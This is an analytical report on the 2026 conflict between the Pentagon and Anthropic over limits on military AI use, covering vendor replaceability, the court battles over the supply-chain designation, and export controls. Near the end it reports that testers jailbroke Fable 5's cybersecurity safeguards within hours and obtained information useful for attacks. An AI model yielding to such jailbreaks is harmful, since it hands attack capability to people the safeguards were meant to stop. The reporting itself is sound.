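The proposed terms for civilian agencies became milder in June. An early draft from the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft did not define that phrase, as the law firm Thompson Hine notes. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version dropped the licence and gave contractors written notice and a chance to correct a fault before termination for cause.

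### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

Pentagon officials could agree with Amodei about the dangers of surveillance and still object to his terms. A commander may use software from several suppliers in one operation, and cannot easily plan around several sets of private rules whose meaning is disputable. The supplier does not know the classified facts, and its policy may change with its management or shareholders. If it wrongly withholds a useful tool in wartime, nobody outside the company can correct it, whereas voters and Congress can correct a foolish government policy. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth's position was that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI.

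Amodei answers that the two limits concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military. The Pentagon knew about them in advance and could plan for them, so they are very different from a supplier cutting off a service during a battle. This answers the fear of a sudden veto well, but it does not settle borderline cases. A missile-defence system that fires by itself while an operator watches is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but it may not be fully autonomous under Amodei's definition, because a human is still involved. Someone has to decide which definition applies, and military commanders would not want to wait for a company's lawyers to do so.

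The supplier's case is strongest on reliability. The Pentagon's directive requires proof that a weapon works in realistic conditions, and honest testers should consider a maker's warning as evidence. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had neither trained nor evaluated its general-purpose models for use in weapons, and that current ones are too large and slow to run on a drone. Hegseth has said he prefers speed to caution, so suppliers have some reason to doubt that the tests will be thorough. But reliability can improve, and Amodei does not rule out fully autonomous weapons forever. His argument therefore supports a limit that ends when a model passes agreed tests, rather than a permanent ban.

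Surveillance is a harder case for the supplier, because better technology makes the problem worse and only a change in the law would resolve it. Members of both parties have criticised the purchase of Americans' data, but Congress has not prohibited it. A government can fairly object to a company imposing the rule instead. The company can reply that it is not stopping anyone from buying or analysing the data, only refusing to let its own product be used for it. That reply is more convincing when there are many good suppliers. If the few developers at the frontier all insisted on the same limit, together they would have something close to a veto. The Pentagon's standard clause creates the opposite problem, because a developer that objects to one lawful use must give up all its defence business.

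The March addition to OpenAI's contract suggests that a compromise on surveillance was possible. Within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon agreed to a clause on purchased data that was in some ways stricter. OpenAI says that officials regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. But Anthropic wanted to prohibit some lawful uses, while OpenAI first accepted all lawful purposes and then had the Pentagon put its own understanding of a limit in the contract. That difference may have mattered more than the prohibitions themselves to officials who cared mainly about who makes the rules.

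## Reducing dependence on a single AI supplier

A state can make sure it can replace an AI developer instead of trying to command it. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from several companies.

A supplier has three kinds of power over a military customer: it can refuse a use, change the model so that a task that used to work now fails, or withdraw the model altogether. Six measures reduce these powers to different degrees.

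| Measure | Refusal | Change | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers behind a common interface | Ends, unless all refuse | Stays | Ends, unless all withdraw |
| Fixed model version | Stays | Ends | Stays if the supplier runs the model |
| Right to return to an earlier version | Stays | Becomes reversible | Stays if the supplier holds the old copy |
| Government testing before updates | Stays, but shows up earlier | Ends if the government can reject an update | Stays |
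| Hosting on government machines | Stays | Ends | Ends for the installed copy |
| Downloadable weights | Ends if the government can retrain the model | Ends | Ends for the downloaded copy |

A common interface is software that puts every model's input and output into the same format, so an administrator can send a task to a different model by changing a setting. However, a prompt that works well on Claude may still work badly on Gemini. Nor does a common interface help if every good developer objects to the same use.

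A customer with a fixed version keeps running exactly the model it tested. Claude already worked this way on classified networks, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. But a fixed model falls behind competing models. The right to return to an earlier version is of little use unless someone has kept the old weights, the prompts written for them and enough computers to run them.

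Before accepting a new version of a model, officials could run the same tasks on it and the old version and count the new errors and refusals, though they cannot make the supplier fix them. Testing takes time, which makes Hegseth's 30-day target for new models harder to meet. Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the June memorandum dropped its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The June memorandum did order standard test methods and a test range, so the administration seems to want faster testing rather than none.

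Hosting a model on government machines stops the supplier from altering it remotely or switching it off. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that the department was moving several models into "government-owned environments", according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?* But the model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, unless the developer publishes the weights and the government retrains them. Even then, the government depends on the developer to publish the next model.

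### A design for replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, combine most of these measures in one system. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records and who gives final approval. They warn that a supplier can weaken this control unintentionally, because staff may adjust their expectations to what the dominant model will and won't do.

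In Wei and Shu's six-layer design, commercial models only do analysis, and the state owns the software around them. In a hypothetical case, an analyst wants a list of likely missile sites from 500 intelligence reports.

1. The input layer labels each report with its source and reliability.
2. A commercial model lists the sites in a standard format. It cannot issue commands.
3. The orchestration layer, which belongs to the state, chooses the model. If that model refuses or is unavailable, this layer sends the task to another model or falls back on a slower method, such as a manual search.
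4. The constraint layer applies the military's own rules, for example by sending any site near a hospital to a lawyer.
5. An authorised officer decides whether to act on the list.
6. The audit layer records the model, version, prompt and human decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

This design would work well when a model openly refuses, because software can detect the refusal and try another model. It would work less well when a model leaves a site off the list, because the officer reviewing the list may not know that a site is missing. Giving the same task to two models would help, unless both make the same mistake. The design also transfers the power to set limits from the supplier to the state. Whether it addressed Anthropic's worry about surveillance would then depend on the rules that the state wrote for the fourth layer.

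Wei and Shu propose a design but report no experiments, and they withhold their internal methods as trade secrets, which makes independent testing difficult. Shu also works at an institute named after the design, the "Energetic Paradigm". Their most useful idea is that any buyer could ask, before signing a contract, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

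### The argument for holding the weights

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights controls the capability, because it can run the model on a network with no outside connection and retrain it on classified data without involving a supplier. OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

Grogan is right about the copy a government already has, but overstates how good that copy is likely to be. In March 2026 Grogan wrote that open models had reached frontier performance. Four months later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi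 K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might get less out of them.

The Pentagon's choices also weaken Grogan's case. Six months after OpenAI published gpt-oss, officials were still fighting for fewer limits on Claude, and they then signed a contract for models that OpenAI runs itself. They would have had little reason to do either if freely available models had met their needs. Grogan predicts that the most capable AI will come from classified programmes, but concedes that the claims about those programmes are largely inferred. Grogan's argument, like Wei and Shu's paper, is about what governments should do and includes no field test.

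A government could also negotiate for a private copy of a model whose weights are not public, much as classified networks ran a private copy of Claude, and for the right to retrain it. Dees (2026), in *A retired general’s warning*, prefers that Washington invest in open models that it and its allies can audit and run without outside limits, but he does not estimate their cost.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

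The removal of Claude is the closest thing to a real test of whether the military can replace an AI supplier. The Pentagon was poorly placed to do so because Claude had been the only model in its classified cloud. xAI had recently signed a classified agreement, but sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) doubted that its model, Grok, was an equivalent replacement. Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems.

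Almost three weeks into the six-month phase-out, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some parts of the military moved sooner. A Marine colonel said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

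*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report published by Military Times, explains why replacing Claude was slow. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel. Others stalled, and a federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping for a settlement.

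Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after the order and over a month late. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also describes Claude as embedded in Maven. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, unless some Maven users switched much later than others.

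The Pentagon may have continued to use Claude even after the October statement. Asked in a November CNBC interview whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not do so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer does not rule out other uses. None of these officials gave a figure for the total cost.

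Seven months is less than the contractor estimated, but it is a long time during a war. It probably overstates the technical difficulty, since some of the delay came from staff who did not want to switch. It is also little guide to how the Pentagon would cope with a sudden loss, because the installed copies of Claude kept working throughout. The mission continued by Wei and Shu's test, but mainly because of those copies, since the Pentagon had no substitute ready.

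### What replaceability costs

One drawback is that the replacement may be worse. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok far faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, neither man offered measurements, and the models had changed between the two statements.

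The restrictions on government systems may matter more than the choice of model. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox, and a better model would not remove those restrictions.

Downloadable models have security problems too. An adversary can download the same weights, search them for weaknesses and train the safeguards out. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made versions that would not refuse dangerous requests, to see what an attacker could do with them, and decided that the benefits of release outweighed the risk. Many of the most capable open models are Chinese, so a Western defence ministry that used one would have to trust a model whose training it did not observe. Running the model on an isolated network would make it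 harder for a hidden flaw to leak secrets but not stop the model from giving bad advice.

Fewer people may also understand each system, because a military with four suppliers has to spread its expertise across four models. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way, so operators who have learned when to distrust Claude must learn again with its successor. If a military retrains an open model itself, it may produce a version that nobody outside the government has tested and that the original developer has no duty to support. The June memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of outside AI specialists. The agencies will be competing with AI companies for these people.

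### States that host no frontier developer

The US government can try to command a developer that it fails to replace, but most governments do not have that option. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide in response to an American export order. The French president then warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Armies can also depend on American platforms, such as Maven, which NATO has bought.

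Building a frontier model at home is unrealistic for nearly all of these states. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and developers must keep reinvesting to stay at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying more modest capabilities:

- **Computers** to run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
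- **Adapted models** for national languages and priorities, at a few million dollars each.
- **Testers and engineers**, at tens of millions of dollars a year.

Older capabilities also get cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore afford something like last year's model. That is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, but it may not be enough against an attacker using the latest model.

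Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, to keep an open model in reserve, and to practise switching to it. This advice suits a hospital or a bank better than an army, because the two main producing countries are the United States and China, and few American allies would trust a Chinese service with military secrets. Their second supplier would probably be American too, so a single government could cut off both.

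The reserve model therefore matters most for defence, but it is also exposed to political decisions. In July, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing new ones. A state is safer storing the weights itself than relying on a website or a hosted service. It also needs suitable hardware. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model.

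The United Kingdom has followed much of this approach. It has strong researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a £500 million fund backs domestic AI firms. A group of British companies is building an open national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Britain also has its own testers at the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. But a single frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

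These investments would let Britain keep working with weaker models if it lost access to American ones, but they cannot guarantee access to the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that securing that access is mainly a diplomatic problem, and that dependent states should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They acknowledge that they generalise from one episode, but an older case supports their concern. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Building an independent alternative would be harder with AI, because a frontier model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

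## Excluding a developer from defence supply chains

A supply-chain-risk designation is an official finding that lets a US agency remove a supplier's products from its own systems and keep them out of its contractors' work. This goes further than ending purchases from a supplier whose terms the agency dislikes. Congress gave the Pentagon this power with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. In March 2026 the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, an American company, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it acted lawfully.

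### How exclusion works

An exclusion begins with a written finding. Hegseth signed the finding on Anthropic on 3 March, on the recommendation of two senior officials. The only analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

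The order then reaches contractors through a clause in their contracts that forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A legal commentary in the National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports defence work, or an office program with Claude built in that the whole staff uses. Contractors have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. Some may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to work out which uses the clause allows.

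Customers outside defence have no legal duty to react, but more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's measures meant for them. Some investors raised similar concerns.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February had gone further, barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, but Hegseth had still not withdrawn it six months later. In the meantime, several law firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

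### Two statutes with different wording

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through the Pentagon's technology suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
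| Other findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the company | Not in the statute | Yes, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | A trial court in California | An appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won on 25 September 2026 |

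The two designations also place different duties on contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers gave assurances that under section 3252 a contractor could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But the clause that implements the section 4713 order covers "using" a product as well as supplying it. An engineer who wrote missile-tracking code with Claude might therefore comply with the section 3252 designation but breach the section 4713 one.

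The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed to win under only one of them to leave contractors at risk.

### The two lawsuits

Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour after that. Michael dated his memo 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

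On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the two directives and the section 3252 designation. Anthropic had asked the Washington court for a similar pause, or stay, of the section 4713 exclusion, but the court refused on 8 April. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the three judges accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they were unwilling to manage the military's AI purchases during a war, and described the potential harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

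These two orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. The Pentagon reconsidered its decision in the spring and upheld it. Anthropic challenged that outcome too, and the Washington court joined the two cases in June.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the Washington court ruled against the company by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

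On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to hear the case, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The exclusion stays in force until the full court acts.

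### Why training a model to refuse counted as manipulation

Katsas relied on the ordinary meaning of "manipulate", which he took to be "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic quotes this reading in its petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so it deliberately controls how the product functions. Katsas added that the government faced a "certainty" of such control rather than a mere risk, because Anthropic imposes its restrictions openly, as the conservative site RedState reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

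Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited the whole definition to hostile acts. The majority disagreed, finding that "manipulate", which the definition uses both for what someone does to a product and for the effect on its function, does not always imply bad intent. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute covers what a supplier does, regardless of motive. This makes practical sense for a commander, because software that refuses a task in battle is equally useless whatever its maker intended.

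The majority could also explain why Lin had reached a different result. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, and both words suggest hostility. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found none in Anthropic's conduct.

Henderson thought the majority had misread the list. Under a long-standing rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. For example, a library that banned anyone who might "vandalise, deface or otherwise alter" a book would not mean to ban bookbinders. She therefore read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not empowered the Pentagon to punish an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing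 En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

The majority's argument also has a factual weakness. As the California court found, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The refusals the majority cited were separate problems, which Anthropic had since resolved. Katsas connected the refusals to the limits by finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

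But every frontier developer can do this. OpenAI runs filters that can block the Pentagon's requests as they arrive, so its service fits the majority's definition at least as well as an installed copy of Claude does. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If the definition covers every developer, the defence secretary's judgement determines which ones are excluded.

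The Pentagon's defenders would accept that, because they think the secretary should make this judgement. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to replace Claude but a weaker reason for a designation, since Anthropic had offered to help with the replacement and the Pentagon could have ended the contract in the ordinary way.

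The majority answered that Hegseth was entitled to make a "clean break" because checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. But Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered any milder measure. Section 3252 requires the letters sent to congressional committees to discuss the alternatives, and Hegseth's six identical letters did not. The risk assessment should also have come from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence instead of Michael.

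### Retaliation or a contract dispute

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says, even with a measure that would otherwise be lawful. The two courts disagreed about why the government had punished the developer.

Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the government had failed to show it would have taken them anyway.

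The Washington majority found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei had published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a term the department considered essential. The judges' April order had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

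The two courts drew different conclusions from the continued negotiations. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this showed that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur and were willing to make a quiet deal after punishing it in public. The majority thought the continued talks were evidence against retaliation.

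Part of the conflict arises because the courts were judging different measures. Lin reviewed the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Neither had much to do with the safety of military software, and both announcements attacked the company's politics, so the evidence of retaliation is strong. The Washington court was reviewing only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which is a more natural response to a supplier that rejects the Pentagon's terms. Even so, Michael cited both the contract terms and the publicity in his memo, and a court has to decide whether the Pentagon would have acted on the contract terms alone.

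The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Michael assumed in his memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have corrected him, but it did not see the memo until after it had sued. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March and left it out of his next one a week later. The government then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" future version. The Washington majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision. A hearing would at least have changed the reasons, though it may well not have changed the result, since Hegseth had called his decision "final" before Michael wrote the memo.

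### Could an ordinary software update qualify?

The commentary in the National Law Review warns that the Washington ruling could apply to standard commercial software. A firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government a service, and a firm that sends updates could "manipulate" a program. The table applies each reading of the law to invented cases.

| Case | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, Henderson |
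|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier hides code that sends data to a foreign state | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A developer openly trains its model to refuse some tasks | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A routine update removes a feature the army uses | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A cloud company suspends service over an unpaid bill | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
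| A contract forbids a use that the product allows | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

The warning is right about the definition. An update changes how a program operates, its maker intends the change, and on the majority's reading the reason for the change doesn't matter. The last case is less certain because the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its contract through training, and the maker of a simpler product may have no such ability.

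Even when the definition is met, the secretary can exclude a developer only after finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. For a routine update, a milder measure is almost always available. The Pentagon could turn off automatic updates, test each new version, or keep the old one. A court that enforced this requirement strictly would reject most exclusions based on routine updates.

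The majority did not apply very strict scrutiny. It accepted delay, expense and uncertainty as reasons for a complete break, and those reasons apply to almost any widely installed software. A defence secretary is still unlikely to exclude a major software company over an update, because the Pentagon would suffer too. The more realistic danger is a threat during contract talks. Henderson described the choice a contractor would then face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." A small supplier with no money for a lawsuit might well agree.

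### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. This was part of the several billion dollars it feared losing in 2026. The forecast comes from the party asking for protection, although the government offered no evidence against it.

Most of the recorded losses came in the four weeks before the injunction. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner, which had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency not involved in the dispute. Trade associations for government contractors reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their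 members had to rebuild products that contained work done with Claude, and feared that the government could treat them the same way without warning.

The Washington majority doubted that the exclusion had badly damaged the company's reputation, noting reports that its value had risen above $900 billion.

Lin gave little weight to the company's growth after March because her injunction had already suspended the measures before her. That reasoning is fair for the government-wide ban and the ban on all dealings with contractors, which might have done serious harm if they had lasted, but it is less persuasive for the section 4713 exclusion, which no court suspended. Anthropic's rising valuation suggests that investors can value a frontier developer highly even when the Pentagon has excluded it. It cannot show what the company would have been worth without the exclusion, because demand for AI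 was growing so fast that it could have hidden a large loss.

The court rulings therefore removed the more expensive part of the penalty. A developer that refuses a Pentagon term in future can still expect to lose its defence business, but has some reason to hope that judges will protect its other business.

### Does exclusion change a firm's conduct?

Neither the threat of exclusion nor the exclusion itself persuaded Anthropic to give up its two limits. During talks over GenAI.mil, before Hegseth made any threats, the company had agreed to remove most of its other restrictions. After the threat it kept exchanging drafts with Michael, but it has not publicly accepted the "any lawful use" term.

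One reason may be that the government offered Anthropic no clear way to end the penalties. A penalty works as an incentive only if the company can end it by changing its behaviour. Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Government lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral judgements, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she was right, the company had little to gain from giving way once the measures began. But Michael's email of 4 March suggests that at least one senior official would still have settled.

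Exclusion probably has more influence on other companies. Lin noted that a public example works by deterring third parties, and the Google employees who failed to stop their company's Pentagon deal in April named Anthropic's treatment as one reason they had lost. But OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's basic term by the day of the designation, so fear of exclusion cannot explain every agreement. That fear is also hard to separate from the wish to win a contract that a competitor has lost.

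A defence secretary who excludes a developer loses access to its models, including those not yet built, whereas a president who dismisses a general can give the army to someone else. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on it. News reports cited by the California court indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos at around the same time. Only weeks earlier, the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of its systems.

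## Government power over the release of models

A developer that the Pentagon excludes can still sell to everyone else, but a government that controls release can block those sales too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. At the time, the White House was asking developers to voluntarily show officials their new models early.

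### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending it abroad can be an export, and so can sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a German engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany because the engineer could take the knowledge back.

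In an is-informed letter, the department privately tells one company that a named item now needs a licence. The requirement binds only that company and applies without any general rule, whereas most licence requirements cover published categories of items and bind every exporter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before announcing a wider restriction.

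In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A January 2025 rule covered only model weights, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who sends Claude a question receives text, not weights or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

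The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the statute requires before the department identifies such a technology.

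Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered part of this question at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licence applications. His answer explains why other departments did not have to approve the letter, but not how the department could call the models an emerging technology without the steps the members had described.

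### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. A jailbreak, a method of getting round those safeguards, could therefore give an ordinary customer some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for the selected organisations.

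On launch day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access, and that after two more days it sometimes worked for multi-step attacks. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude, found another. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, by phone that Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House then asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that he declined.

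The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention.

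Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, points out that many businesses connect a model to their own software. If an American company's sales system passed a Canadian employee's request to Fable 5, the company could have broken the rule without noticing.

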